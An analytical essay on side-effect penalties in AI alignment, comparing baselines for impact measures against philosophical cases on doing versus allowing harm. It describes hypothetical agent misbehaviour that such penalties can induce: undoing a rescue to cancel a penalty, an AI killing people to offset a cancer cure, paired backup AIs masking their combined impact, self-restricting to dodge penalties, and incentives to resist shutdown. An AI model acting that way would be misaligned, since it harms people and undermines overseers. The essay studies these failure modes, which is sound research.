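When $\gamma$ is 0.99, the agent saves the valley unless the flood task is at least a hundred times as likely as the dry one. This rescue is interference under the definition because the agent departs from the default for a purpose other than its task, just as it does when it takes the sushi.

To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues introduced an imaginary reference agent that follows the default policy. The real agent collects the bonus for a later task only if the reference agent can also complete that task, and no sooner than the reference agent does. In world A, the reference agent ends up in a flooded valley, so the real agent gets no bonus for the dry-valley task and loses that reason to close the sluice. They proved that with this change, no policy earns a larger bonus than the default in worlds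 without chance events.

In the sushi world, the agent interfered once per episode without the reference agent and never with it. A version that used a neural network to estimate the bonus interfered 0.64 times per episode without the reference agent and 0.05 times with it.

Comparing the agent's actions with doing nothing is harder when chance affects the outcome. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna imagined a person who has a 10 percent chance of walking in and eating the sushi. If the person would have come, the agent should leave the sushi alone. If nobody would have come, destroying the sushi is a side effect caused by the agent. Averaging over the two possibilities gives neither answer, because the agent needs to know what would have happened on this occasion. In a simulator, a designer can use the same random numbers to run the agent's actions and the do-nothing baseline. Krakovna did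 not find this satisfying, since it is unclear how to do this in the real world.

Under the do-nothing baseline, an agent that only takes null actions is always in its baseline state, and every measure discussed so far gives zero deviation between a state and itself. This matters for rescue because the agent receives no penalty for letting a harm happen, however large the harm. Designers want this property, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline partly because it guarantees that not acting incurs no penalty.

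In their paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues justified the do-nothing baseline by arguing that doing nothing can have bad outcomes, but the agent does not cause them, so they are not side effects of its actions. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes comparison with a world in which the agent takes no action as common in the field. The justification assumes that an agent causes only what would not have happened without it, and philosophers have found counterexamples to several versions of that claim.

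### The world without the agent

One way to separate doing harm from allowing it is to ask whether the harm would have occurred if the agent had never existed. This test works for the two drowning cases in *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. The man whose head someone pushed under water would have lived if that person had never existed, whereas the man in deep water would have drowned anyway. A never-deployed baseline applies the same test to a machine.

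The philosopher Shelly Kagan discussed a case in which the test fails. The youngest son of a king squanders his inheritance and begs his elder brother, now king, for food. The new king refuses and the younger brother starves. If the elder brother had never existed, the younger would have inherited the throne and had plenty to eat. By the test, the new king killed his brother, though he plainly only let him die.

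The same structure appears when an AI takes over a person's job. Suppose a town replaces its lifeguard with an AI that controls a rescue drone. A swimmer starts to struggle, the AI leaves the drone on its pad, and the swimmer drowns. If the town had never deployed the AI, the lifeguard would have been on duty and saved the swimmer, so the never-deployed baseline counts the drowning as the AI's impact. The do-nothing baseline compares the outcome with one in which the AI sits idle and the lifeguard has already gone. The swimmer drowns there too, so under this baseline the AI has had no impact. Krakovna's group presented never deploying the agent and always taking the null action as two ways of defining inaction, but they give opposite results in this case.

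The never-deployed result is more attractive for the lifeguard than for the king, because the machine replaced a real protection for the swimmers. But the town removed that protection, and the baseline attributes the loss to the AI. The comparison is useful to the town when it decides whether to install the AI, but it is less suitable as a penalty on the AI's later conduct, because it mixes the effects of that conduct with the effects of the town's decision.

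Using the human lifeguard as the baseline also rewards the AI for imitating the lifeguard. A symmetric measure penalizes the AI as much for saving a swimmer the human would have missed as for losing one the human would have saved. A one-sided measure would normally remove the penalty for the extra rescue.

The never-deployed world is also hard to define. Armstrong and Levinstein noted that if something blocked the signal that switches the AI on, people would probably try again, so the world without the AI would soon contain it. They suggested that designers might stop the AI from taking such attempts into account, but did not work out the details. They also recommended sealing the AI in a box so that nobody could see whether it was running, which would keep the two worlds as similar as possible, but an AI working as a lifeguard could not do its job under those conditions.

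The do-nothing world also changes over time. Krakovna said in the interview that if an agent acts continuously, this world becomes more and more different from the actual one, and the penalty comes to depend on how much time has passed. In the beach example, this drift can reverse the result. If the AI had sat idle since May, someone might have drowned in June, and the town would have rehired its lifeguard by July. A swimmer whom the AI ignores in August would have survived in that world, so the drowning counts as the AI's impact, though the same neglect in the first week of May would have counted as nothing. The stepwise baseline avoids the drift because it changes only the latest action, so it never penalizes the AI for standing by.

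### Stand-ins and backup AIs

One could deal with the king by asking what would have happened if the agent had been absent. The philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder objected with a case about an SS officer, Franz, who tortures someone to death. Had Franz stayed home with a sore throat, or never existed, his friend Hans would have tortured the victim in the same way at the same time. The victim would have died either way, so on this test Franz merely allowed the death. But Franz obviously killed the victim, and Hans's readiness to do the same doesn't excuse him.

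AI designers call the same difficulty the problem of the backup AI. *Low impact*, an article on the AI alignment site Arbital, credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing it first. Two AIs share a task, and if either stops working, the other takes over all of it. Each AI calculates that if it took the null action, the other would do nearly all of its share. Each therefore rates its own impact as close to zero, even though their combined impact is very large.

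An agent can even build its own Hans, a backup that would act in its place. Building the backup in the first round adds no impact, because the two together carry out the steps the agent would have carried out alone. In the second round, each can claim that the other would have acted anyway.

For example, suppose two agents control the sluice in world B, and each will open it if the other does not. The valley floods, and each agent's do-nothing baseline is also a flooded valley, so both penalties are zero. A larger scaling factor $\beta$ doesn't help, because it multiplies zero. The never-deployed and stepwise baselines fail in the same way if the other agent responds quickly enough. Only the starting-state baseline penalizes the flood, but it is also the baseline that led agents to take the sushi.

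Armstrong and Levinstein proposed making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and to what they produce. The proposal resembles their arrangement for deflecting the asteroid, in which each AI cares only about worlds where the other is off. They called it a patch for a particular problem, and warned that designers stop patching an idea when they can't think of more objections, which may happen before the idea is safe.

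Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) offer a more general fix in *Counterfactual harm*. They measure harm as the loss in a person's utility compared with what would have happened under a default action. In their version of Franz and Hans, Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs just before Eve would have. If the clubs are worth 1 to Bob, the simple comparison gives a harm of zero, because Eve would have taken them anyway.

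Richens and colleagues block the causal path through Eve by holding her to what she actually did, which was nothing, and changing only what Alice did. Bob then keeps his clubs, so Alice's theft has a harm of 1. The same step works for Franz. If Hans stays idle, as he actually did, the victim lives when Franz doesn't act.

Blocking the path is not always right, however. Richens and colleagues describe two further cases:

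- Bob has two dollars. Alice steals one of them, which prevents Eve, a better thief, from stealing both.
- Eve is about to torture Bob to death. Alice is too far away to stop her, so she shoots Bob, who dies painlessly.

The two cases have the same causal model, and in both, Bob's outcome is worth 2 if both women leave him alone, 1 if Alice acts, and 0 if only Eve acts. Alice therefore causes a harm of 1 in both cases if the calculation keeps Eve idle, and no harm in either if it lets Eve respond. Intuitively, Alice harms Bob when she steals from him but not when she spares him the torture, and no single rule about Eve gives both results.

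Richens and colleagues conclude that someone must choose which causal paths are relevant to the question. They explain their own choice in the shooting case by Alice's purpose, since she fires because of what Eve would otherwise do. Purpose is a fact about the agent, so a designer might be able to record it without any information about values. But the thief also moves first because she has seen Eve, so purpose in this sense does not distinguish the cases.

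As in the example of the flood renamed as the end of a disease, a calculation can give different answers for Alice's two acts only if the designer adds something that distinguishes theft from mercy.

### When the null action is not a safe default

The philosopher Alan Donagan proposed a narrower comparison. He imagined the agent still in the world but standing back at the relevant moment and letting nature take its course, as if asleep or in a trance. If the harm would have happened anyway, the agent allowed it; otherwise, the agent did it. The null action is a close mechanical equivalent, and the stepwise baseline applies it at the relevant moment. Donagan's test handles the king correctly, since a king in a trance would not have fed his brother either.

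Jonathan Bennett, another philosopher, replied with a case in which an alarm will sound if a man named Henry pushes a button. A muscle spasm that Henry can barely control is about to jerk his hand onto the button, but he holds his hand still. If he had been in a trance, the spasm would have set off the alarm, so by Donagan's test Henry has actively kept the alarm silent. Bennett thought it more natural to say that Henry simply refrained from setting it off.

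Henry's body does something when he stops controlling it, and so do many machines. Krakovna and colleagues gave the example of an agent driving a car along a winding road, where at any moment the null action would lead to a crash. Like Henry, the agent has to keep exerting control for things to stay ordinary. A one-sided measure, unlike an absolute one, lets it steer without penalty, but also ignores any loss that the crash would have caused anyway, so the agent can do more damage without penalty when the result of doing nothing is worse. In their example, the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash. By the same reasoning, it wouldn't be penalized for breaking a passenger's wrist if the crash would have killed the passenger.

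Following the road would be a better default than letting go of the wheel, but Krakovna and colleagues noted that such a default is hard to define without referring to the task. In their paper on future tasks, they assumed that the default policy was given and left the choice of it to later work. Krakovna said in 2021 that doing nothing is not well defined in the real world, and that there may be no elegant way to choose a baseline.

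Kagan found that the distinction between doing and allowing disappears if we compare what the agent did with what would have happened if it had not done that. If someone watches Maude drown and would have saved her by reacting differently, the watcher's reaction counts as doing harm. In the dam example, the agent that stands idle in world A would be compared with one that closes the sluice, and would be penalized for the flood as if it had caused it. The distinction survives only if the designer fixes one action as the default and measures every other action against it.

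Richens and colleagues accept this and say the user must choose the default for each question. The natural default is a placebo when asking whether a medicine is harmful, and standard clinical practice when asking whether a doctor was negligent. In the golf clubs example, the choice of default determines whether there is any harm. If Alice decides not to give Bob a set of clubs, she has not harmed him, because the default is that she keeps them. If Alice is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands them over, and the same refusal causes a harm of 1. The clubs stay where they are in both cases, so the difference in harm comes from what Alice owes Bob.

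For the lifeguard, the baseline could be what a competent lifeguard would do. The AI would then be penalized for letting the swimmer drown, so the penalty would require the rescue rather than just permit it. Unlike the starting-state baseline, this one would not lead the AI to take anyone's lunch, because a competent lifeguard wouldn't do that. But the designer has written an obligation into the baseline, so the penalty no longer meets the strict test of neutrality. The obligation is at least narrow, closer to a job description than to a theory of human values.

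Other formal work leaves the same choice to the user. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) uses a default level of utility instead of a default action, assumes for the purposes of its definition that the level is given, and acknowledges that judgments of harm depend heavily on it. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its agent the utility

$$R_t(a) = Y_t(a) - \beta \cdot HR(X_t; a, a')$$

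where $Y_t(a)$ is the outcome of action $a$, $X_t$ describes the situation, and $HR$ is the rate at which $a$ causes harm compared with a reference action $a'$. The designer either specifies $a'$ in advance or takes it from a baseline policy. If $a'$ is to stand by, an agent that stands by has caused no harm.

### Killing by not acting

The researcher Adam Shimi raised this problem in the comments on Krakovna's forum post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (both in 2020), which describes a moving car that will hit a pedestrian unless the agent brakes. Shimi observed that the baseline outcome is sometimes desirable and sometimes not, and asked whether an impact measure should assign a value to it. The agent could then be penalized for departing from a good baseline but not from a bad one.

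Krakovna answered that the baseline represents what happens by default and is meant to filter out effects the agent did not cause. To specify what should happen, designers would usually need human input for each environment, which impact measures are meant to avoid. Shimi explained that killing someone by not acting feels different from not killing someone by not acting. Krakovna replied that impact measures "don't consider these kinds of judgments". She argued that an agent is not responsible for a death that occurs when nobody has deployed it, and that doing nothing is analogous to never being deployed. She suspected that Shimi's intuition came partly from the word "killing", and asked whether the question would remain without that word.

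Shimi then suggested comparing both options with the current state. The pedestrian is alive now, so hitting the pedestrian would be a bigger change than braking. Turner liked this baseline but said it gives the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. The agent is running now and could keep running, so allowing people to switch it off would count as a large loss. This baseline would also count somebody eating the sushi as a loss, for the same reason the starting-state baseline does. Turner instead suggested training a simpler policy to represent what normally happens and using that as the default, which would move the question of what should happen into that policy's training.

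Krakovna's analogy between idleness and absence is open to an objection that Bennett made against counterfactual accounts in general. Defenders of these accounts reason that people are not responsible for what happens in a world where they do not exist, and so are not responsible in an otherwise identical world where they exist but do nothing. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports that Bennett thought "only a muddle" could make these two situations look alike. Someone who could have prevented the outcome and did not has made a choice, and the outcome is a consequence of that choice, whereas someone who does not exist has nothing to do with it.

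The objection applies with some force to the lifeguard AI. An AI that was never installed has no drone to launch, while the one on the beach has a drone, can see the swimmer, and follows a policy that selects the null action. If the swimmer drowns either way, a penalty based on the difference between the two worlds is zero, but this doesn't show that the AI's choice is as innocent as its absence would have been.

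A designer can accept Bennett's point and still use the do-nothing baseline. The penalty is only an incentive, so a zero penalty for inaction need not mean that inaction is blameless. The designer might choose it to stop the agent from running people's lives. Krakovna said in the AXRP interview that interference has a lot to do with human autonomy, and this is a better reason for the baseline than the analogy with absence. But it is a moral reason, strong when a person is about to eat lunch and weak when a swimmer is calling for help.

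## When the agent should undo what it has done

Under the do-nothing baseline, a successful rescue leaves a lasting difference between the world and the baseline. Suppose an operator rewards the agent for closing the sluice in world A. The valley stays dry, but in the baseline it floods, and the penalty applies to any measured difference between the two at every later step. Once the agent has collected the reward, its best move may be to reopen the sluice.

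### The vase that goes back on the belt

Krakovna and colleagues used the vase on the conveyor belt to test for this kind of offsetting. The agent earns its 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, moving costs nothing, and an episode lasts 20 steps. The designers want the agent to remove the vase and then stay put. With the do-nothing baseline, events can take another course:

1. The agent takes the vase off the belt and collects the 50 points.
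2. In the baseline, where the agent never acted, the vase reaches the end of the belt and breaks.
3. The agent now pays a penalty at each step because its world contains a whole vase and the baseline does not.
4. The agent puts the vase back on the belt. The vase breaks, the two worlds match again, and the penalty stops.

The agent keeps its 50 points because the designers attached them to the act of removing the vase. An agent with no penalty at all scored 0.98, on a scale where 1 is the desired behavior and 0 is a broken vase. Every penalty with the starting-state or stepwise baseline also did well. With the do-nothing baseline, the result depended on the deviation measure:

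| Measure, with the do-nothing baseline | Discounted | Undiscounted |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of reaching the baseline state | Put the vase back | Left it off |
| Relative reachability, one-sided | Put the vase back | Left it off |
| Relative reachability, absolute | Put the vase back | Put the vase back |
| Attainable utility, one-sided | Mixed results | Not tested |
| Attainable utility, absolute | Put the vase back | Not tested |

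Krakovna and colleagues attribute the mixed result to learning that had not converged, and they left out undiscounted attainable utility for the same reason.

The penalties for the rescue in world A explain the pattern. The undiscounted one-sided penalty is 0 because the agent could still flood the valley, so the agent gains nothing by reopening the sluice. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the penalty is only 0.005, but the agent incurs it at every step and can end it without losing any points. With $\beta$ at 10 and 20 steps left, reopening the sluice reduces the total penalty by 1 point. Under an absolute penalty of about 1/2, it reduces the total by about 100 points.

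The undiscounted one-sided version therefore leaves the rescue unpenalized only while the disaster remains possible. An agent that welded the sluice shut would protect the valley better, but it would be penalized because it could no longer reach the flooded state. This version also doesn't penalize any change that the agent could reverse. Krakovna and colleagues advise designers who want to penalize reversible changes to use the stepwise baseline.

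Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, described a more alarming case on Arbital. Someone asks an AI to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. The cure lowers the annual global death rate, so the AI kills enough people to return the rate to what it would have been without the cure. The cancer stays cured, and the victims need not be the people who were ill. A measure can allow this kind of offsetting if it tracks only a total, because it then counts every death the same. Relative reachability counts losses separately, so the lives saved would not cancel the penalty for the killings.

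### Starting the comparison afresh

The stepwise baseline removes the incentive by comparing each action with doing nothing from the agent's current state. Once the sluice is closed, the next comparison starts from a dry valley. The undiscounted one-sided penalty is 0 if the agent does nothing and 1/2 if it reopens the sluice, so the agent has a reason to leave the sluice closed. The agent is penalized only once for each change, at the step that may also bring the reward. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* gives this as a reason for choosing the stepwise baseline.

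To catch delayed effects, the stepwise baseline needs inaction rollouts, which are forecasts of what happens if the agent takes only null actions from then on. Krakovna and colleagues define the value of a forecast for a goal $x$ as

$$RV_x(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x\!\left(s_{t+k}^{(t)}\right)$$

where $s_{t+k}^{(t)}$ is the state $k$ steps into the forecast and $V_x$ is how well the agent could do at goal $x$ from there. The penalty compares the forecast from the actual state with the forecast from the stepwise baseline.

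Suppose $x$ is having a whole vase, $V_x$ is 1 until the vase breaks and 0 afterwards, and the agent's last action will break the vase after $n$ steps. The forecast is $1-\gamma^n$ from the actual state and 1 from the baseline, so the loss is $\gamma^n$. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the loss is 0.98 for a vase that breaks after 2 steps, 0.37 after 100 steps and less than 0.01 after 500. The agent therefore receives almost no penalty for a harm that arrives slowly enough. Turner's group instead compared the forecasts at a single future step, which is simpler to compute but leaves out everything that happens later.

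The forecasts also assume that the agent takes no further action after its current one. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent in such a forecast could jump but could not prepare to land.

### The open door and the red light

The agent is penalized for a predicted harm when it sets the harm in motion, so it may have no reason to prevent that harm afterwards. Krakovna illustrated this with two examples. In one, an agent opens the front door to go to the store. From the next step on, the open door is part of the stepwise baseline, so the agent has no incentive to close it, even though strangers might walk in. In the other, as Lindner and colleagues retell it, wind from the open door will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and the penalty is the same whether or not it then closes the door and saves the vase.

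In the other example, an agent earns a reward for driving to the far end of a straight road. It accelerates, and the car then keeps its speed by default. There is a red light ahead, and a pedestrian is crossing the road. The forecast at the moment of acceleration includes the collision, so the agent receives the penalty for it then. Once the car is moving, it will hit the pedestrian if the agent does nothing, so the collision brings no further penalty. Braking delays the reward and, under an absolute measure, adds a penalty for changing the default. But under the do-nothing baseline, the car never left its starting point and the pedestrian is alive, so the agent has a reason to brake.

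Lindner and colleagues suggest forecasting with the agent's actual policy instead of null actions. The penalty for opening the door would then be small if the agent planned to close it. But once the door is open, leaving it open is again the default, so an agent that makes a new plan at each step would have no reason to close it.

Stuart Armstrong, commenting on Krakovna's post, argued that the stepwise penalty makes an agent inconsistent over time, meaning that it would give up some reward now to restrict its own choices later. For example, suppose a robot is walking toward a goal under an attainable utility penalty whose only auxiliary goal is to reach a red button elsewhere. Each step changes how soon the robot could reach the button, so each step is penalized. If the robot can first lock its steering so that it cannot turn toward the button for a while, it incurs one penalty for the lock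 and can then walk to its goal without further penalty.

The robot never intended to press the button, so the lock changes only what it could have done. But attainable utility and relative reachability both depend on what the agent could do, so the problem can also arise with the do-nothing and starting-state baselines. An agent that has created a danger might lock away the options it needs to stop the harm.

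### One mechanism, opposite verdicts

In each of the cases so far, the agent has moved the world away from the do-nothing baseline and could move it back.

| What the agent has done | How it could undo the effect | Should it? |
|---|---|---|
| Taken the vase off the belt | Put the vase back | No |
| Cured cancer | Kill enough people to restore the death rate | No |
| Opened the front door | Close the door | Yes |
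| Accelerated toward a red light | Brake | Yes |

In every row, a symmetric penalty with the do-nothing baseline gives the agent a reason to undo the effect, while the stepwise baseline gives it none. Neither matches the last column, because the size of the gap between the world and the baseline does not show whether closing the gap would destroy a benefit or remove a danger.

Undiscounted one-sided relative reachability with the do-nothing baseline does better. The agent incurs no penalty for an intact vase, so it leaves the vase off the belt. A pedestrian's death is penalized as an irreversible loss, so the car brakes. The measure gets both cases right without information about what people value, but it relies on harmful effects being the irreversible ones.

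Undoing an effect can also be harmful, as we can see by renaming the states in the car example, as with the flood and the disease. Accelerating becomes launching a vaccination campaign, the collision becomes the extinction of the disease, and braking becomes calling off the campaign. The agent has already collected its reward for the launch. In the baseline the disease persists, while in the actual world it is about to disappear permanently. The penalty that makes the car brake therefore also gives the agent a reason to call off the campaign.

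Armstrong drew a similar conclusion from the red light example. A pedestrian going from alive to dead is bad, but a pigeon going from the road into the air is fine, so he thought the measure needed information about what the states mean. Krakovna replied that the baseline should encourage the agent to undo any delayed effect, including a startled pigeon. The deviation measure would treat the death as the larger effect, because it removes more options than the pigeon's flight. This answers the pigeon example, but the size of an effect does not determine whether the agent should call off the campaign. Krakovna later agreed that impact measures are unlikely to work entirely without information about meaning. She thought an agent might learn it by observing the world, and that designers could use it to give some states more weight.

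### Rewarding the agent while the task stays done

Krakovna's own test is whether an effect is part of the task. The agent should keep the vase intact because that is the purpose of the task, but it should close the door because opening it was only a means of getting to the store. In their paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues propose using the do-nothing baseline, which allows all offsetting, and relying on the task reward to protect the effects that belong to the task. The agent would earn 1 point in every state where the vase is intact and nothing otherwise, instead of 50 points for removing the vase. They argue that it is reasonable to expect designers to describe what the agent should achieve.

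This works if the reward at each step exceeds the penalty. In the dam example, with an absolute penalty of about 1/2 and $\beta$ at 10, the agent must receive more than about 5 points for every step the valley stays dry. The designer therefore has to reward the right outcome, do so at every step, and take the penalty into account when setting the amount.

Choosing which outcome to reward is harder in the cancer example than in the vase example. If the agent is rewarded in every state where nobody has cancer, it can keep earning the reward while killing people in other ways. To prevent this, the reward has to refer to the lives the cure was meant to save, and so to the reason people wanted the cure.

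Lindner and colleagues add that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also lead the agent to pursue the finished state regardless of its side effects. Some tasks have no finished state and give rewards along the way. An agent that keeps receiving reward after completing its task also has a new reason to resist shutdown. The reward also doesn't protect a rescue outside the task from being undone. If the agent closes the sluice at a passer-by's request while running an errand, no task reward outweighs the penalty for leaving the valley dry.

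When designers cannot write such a reward, Krakovna suggests restarting the do-nothing baseline each time the agent receives a task reward. This requires rewards to be rare and to mark real completion. The agent would then leave the vase off the belt, because the reward for removing it restarts the baseline with the vase already safe. The shopper would still have a reason to close the door, and the driver to brake, because neither has received a reward yet. But the result depends on when the reward arrives. If the driver earned one for delivering a parcel just before reaching the red light, the baseline would restart with the car moving, and the collision would again be the default outcome.

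Lindner and colleagues propose using cause and effect instead. Given a causal graph of the agent and its surroundings, a program could find everything that follows from the goal state, protect those effects and let the agent undo the rest. The vase survives because it is off the belt, so the program protects its survival. The open door is not a consequence of reaching the store, so the agent may close it. This method needs no information about values beyond the goal, but Lindner and colleagues have not extended it to tasks without a distinct goal state.

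Arbital gives a reason to doubt any rule that exempts all the consequences of a completed task. In its example, someone asks an AI to paint all cars pink, and it uses self-replicating pink nanomachines, which then eat bystanders. The deaths are a consequence of painting the cars, just as the owners' surprise at the new color is. The article considers distinguishing the two neutrally, by allowing only consequences that most ways of completing the task would have. Most ways of painting a car lead people to notice the color, and few lead to runaway nanomachines. But when an AI shuts down a nuclear plant, people would want it to err on the side of preventing a radioactive release, even if a typical shutdown had larger consequences.

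### Letting oneself do harm

Designers could also let the agent undo only recent effects. Naiff and Goel think that a short-term incentive to offset may be desirable, because it would lead the agent to close the door. Reversing old changes is more dangerous, since people may have made decisions that depend on them. For example, families may have moved into the valley in the years since the agent closed the sluice. But a time limit also removes the agent's incentive to deal with dangers it created that develop slowly.

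Philosophers discuss a slow danger of this kind in a case called Poisoner. In the morning, someone puts a lethal dose of poison in a teapot from which a man drinks every afternoon. He will die unless the poisoner warns him. The philosopher Jason Hanna observed that a poisoner who gives no warning fails to stop an earlier act from becoming a killing, but that this failure is not itself a killing. The driver approaching the red light is in the same position.

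*Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports two of Hanna's variations. In the first, the poisoner can either warn the man or save five strangers from drowning, and most people intuitively think the poisoner must warn the man. This suggests that letting one's own act kill is worse than merely allowing a death. The law also often imposes a duty to act on people who have created a danger. In the second, five people are about to drink the tea, and the poisoner can reach them only by driving over an unconscious person on a narrow mountain path. Driving over that person seems wrong even to save five, although someone forced to choose between killing one person and killing five should kill one. Letting one's own earlier act cause harm therefore seems worse than merely allowing harm, but not as bad as doing it.

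Each baseline handles one of these variations correctly. Suppose that a one-sided penalty is 1 for killing someone now and $w$ for each person the agent fails to save from its own earlier act. With the do-nothing baseline, $w$ is 1, because the victims would be alive if the agent had never acted. The agent warns the man, but it would also drive over one person to save five. With the stepwise baseline, $w$ is 0, because the agent has already been penalized for the poison. It refuses to drive over anyone but has no reason to warn the man.

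Any $w$ between 0 and 1/5 gives the intuitive answer in both variations. But if driving over the person would be wrong no matter how many people were about to drink, no positive $w$ is small enough. The designer would need to prohibit killing, which a penalty that assigns a finite amount to each death cannot do.

*Letting Climate Change* (2021), by the philosopher Charlotte Franziska Unruh, classifies these cases as a special kind of allowing. She argues that people have special obligations to those they have wronged or can foresee wronging. These obligations are weaker than the duty not to kill but stronger than the ordinary reason to help a stranger. They hold even for a poisoner who is not to blame, for instance because someone mislabeled the sugar jar. If so, a program might need only the causal history to identify the people an agent owes this kind of help. Unruh thinks such cases are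 common wherever effects are slow. For example, a government that funded coal power can later act against the warming it helped cause.

The philosopher Ingmar Persson found "an air of repulsive moral self-indulgence" in caring more about one's own violations of rights than about everyone else's. A designer can avoid this objection, because a machine can be made to undo its own harms without giving its own victims more weight. The designer may want it to prevent the harms it started without making it responsible for preventing all the others.

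However, knowing who started a threat is not always enough to decide whether an agent should undo its action. In Hanna's case Two Buttons, an agent has started a threat that will kill five people. She then presses a button that saves the five but will kill one other person. A second button would save the one but put the five back in danger. Hanna thinks defenders of the doing/allowing distinction would presumably require the agent to press it, since pressing the first button was wrong. Unruh replies that the five are now safe, and that one could argue it is wrong to endanger them again. Unruh thinks the distinction itself supports neither answer.

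Under the do-nothing baseline, whether an AI presses the second button depends on when someone switched it on. If the AI started the threat itself, all six people survive in the baseline. The penalty is 1 for leaving the button alone and 5 for pressing it, so the AI leaves it alone. If the threat was already under way, the five die in the baseline. Leaving the button alone then incurs a penalty of 1 for the person the AI's rescue will kill, while pressing it returns the world to the baseline and incurs no penalty. The AI therefore presses it, and five people die. Unlike in the vase world, the undiscounted one-sided penalty does not prevent this, because the rescue causes irreversible harm.

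In Persson's case Spasm, the agent has performed no earlier act. She feels the start of a spasm that will make her finger pull the trigger of a gun and kill a man unless she suppresses it. Persson argued that whether a twitch comes from inside or outside the body cannot matter morally. Fiona Woollard, whose work Unruh discusses, holds that people have a special responsibility for what their bodies do.

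A designer has to settle this question when defining the null action for a robot. Suppose the robot's arm jerks whenever its controller is idle. If the null action is to leave the controller idle, the jerk is part of doing nothing, and the robot receives no penalty for the person it hits. If the null action is to hold the arm still, the jerk counts as something the robot did.

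## Three definitions of doing harm that might be programmed

If a robot's arm jerks and causes harm while its controller is idle, the robot does harm under one definition of the null action and merely allows it under another. The philosophers Jonathan Bennett, Philippa Foot and Warren Quinn each distinguished doing from allowing without first choosing a default action. A designer can treat their accounts as candidate rules for a program that takes in facts about a situation and returns "doing" or "allowing".

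Bennett (1980) came closest to writing a specification. In *Morality and Consequences*, he wanted a distinction that people could draw before doing any moral thinking, so he kept moral terms out of its definition. He set aside the ordinary contrast between killing and letting die because applying it can require moral judgment. For example, whether someone killed a houseplant by not watering it depends largely on whether watering it was their job.

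Bennett wanted the distinction between doing harm and allowing it not to depend on which verbs a language has. In *Positive and Negative Relevance* (1983), he imagined that English had a verb "ose", meaning not to close something. A railway keeper who failed to close the crossing gate would then have osed it, which sounds like an action. Programmers could also mistake an omission for an action, because they choose the names of an agent's actions and could easily include "ose" among them.

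### Counting the alternatives

Bennett replaced doing and allowing with positive and negative relevance, which compare what the agent did with everything else it could have done. An agent is positively relevant to an outcome if most of the ways it could have behaved would have avoided that outcome, and negatively relevant if most would have led to it. A program would need a list of possible movements and a forecast of whether the harm follows each one.

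In *Negation and Abstention*, Bennett derived the test by asking what is the least one has to know about the agent's conduct, given the facts about the surroundings, to work out that the outcome will occur. Suppose someone goes jogging while a swimmer drowns. The jogging explains the death, but one only needs to know that the jogger did not pull the swimmer out, which would also be true if the jogger had done almost anything else. Bennett calls a fact negative when it is compatible with nearly everything the agent could have done.

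Suppose the jogger has 100 possible movements, and three of them would save the swimmer. The other 97 lead to the drowning, so a jogger who makes one of those allows the drowning. Suppose someone else is standing over a slug with a tub of salt. Three of their 100 movements tip salt onto the slug and kill it, and the other 97 leave it alive, so if they tip the salt, they do the killing.

Bennett did not propose a penalty, but a designer can turn his test into one. Let $V(b)$ be 1 if the victim survives after movement $b$ and 0 otherwise, and let $N$ be the number of possible movements. The penalty for the actual movement $a$ is

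$$\max\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{b} V(b) - V(a),\ 0\right)$$

This is a one-sided penalty whose baseline is an average over all the agent's actions. It is like the stepwise baseline, but with a randomly chosen movement in place of the null action. The swimmer survives after 3 in 100 movements, so letting the swimmer drown has a penalty of 0.03, and a rescue has none. The slug survives after 97 in 100, so salting it has a penalty of 0.97.

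The penalty for standing by is small but not zero, so the agent has a slight reason to help. With a scaling factor $\beta$ of 10, it loses 0.3 by watching the swimmer drown, so it will carry out any rescue for which it loses less than that. The do-nothing baseline gives it no such reason. But the average also brings back a little of the interference problem. If $V$ records whether a dish of sushi still exists, and 3 movements in 100 would take the dish off its conveyor belt, then the agent also receives a penalty of 0.3 for letting a person eat the sushi.

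In the dam example, the penalties depend heavily on which movements are listed. In the original version, the agent could only take the null action or move the sluice. The average is therefore 1/2 in both worlds, and standing idle in world A receives the same penalty of 1/2 as opening the sluice in world B, so the penalty doesn't distinguish allowing the flood from causing it. If the agent has 98 further actions that don't affect the sluice, the penalties become 0.01 for standing idle and 0.99 for opening it. Bennett accepted that his test gives no answer when neither group of movements is much larger than the other.

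### Keeping still and shooting first

Quinn argued against Bennett using two cases, which *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* calls Immobility 1 and Immobility 2. In Immobility 1, if Henry stays still, dust will settle and close a tiny electric circuit, causing an explosion that kills Bill, but any movement will prevent this. In Immobility 2, any movement by Henry will trigger a motion detector and cause the explosion, while staying still will keep Bill alive.

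If Henry has 100 possible movements, including staying still, Bennett's test counts staying still in Immobility 1 as doing harm, because the other 99 would have saved Bill. It counts waving an arm in Immobility 2 as allowing harm, because 99 of the 100 would have killed him. Intuitively, both answers are the wrong way round. Quinn added that Henry may stay still in Immobility 1 if that is necessary to save five other people, but may not move in Immobility 2 to save them.

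The stepwise baseline gets both cases right if the null action is to keep still, but it fails in one of Bennett's own cases, where someone finds himself sitting on another person's chest. Any movement would let her breathe, but if he stays still she will suffocate. Most people would say he kills her by staying where he is.

| What the agent does | Intuitive answer | Penalty with stepwise baseline | Penalty with average baseline |
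|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the swimmer drown | Allowing | 0 | 0.03 |
| Salts the slug | Doing | 1 | 0.97 |
| Stays still in Immobility 1 | Allowing | 0 | 0.99 |
| Waves an arm in Immobility 2 | Doing | 1 | 0.01 |
| Stays sitting on the chest | Doing | 0 | 0.99 |

Using both baselines together would not fully solve the problem. Staying still in Immobility 1 and staying on the chest have the same two penalties, so no formula that combines only these penalties can classify them differently.

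Bennett did not think that a formula should. He held that Henry brings about the explosion by keeping still, and he tried to explain why people think otherwise. In ordinary life, keeping still is nearly always one of many ways of not affecting something, and it takes work to set up a situation in which it is almost the only way to get a result. People therefore assume that someone motionless is allowing whatever happens.

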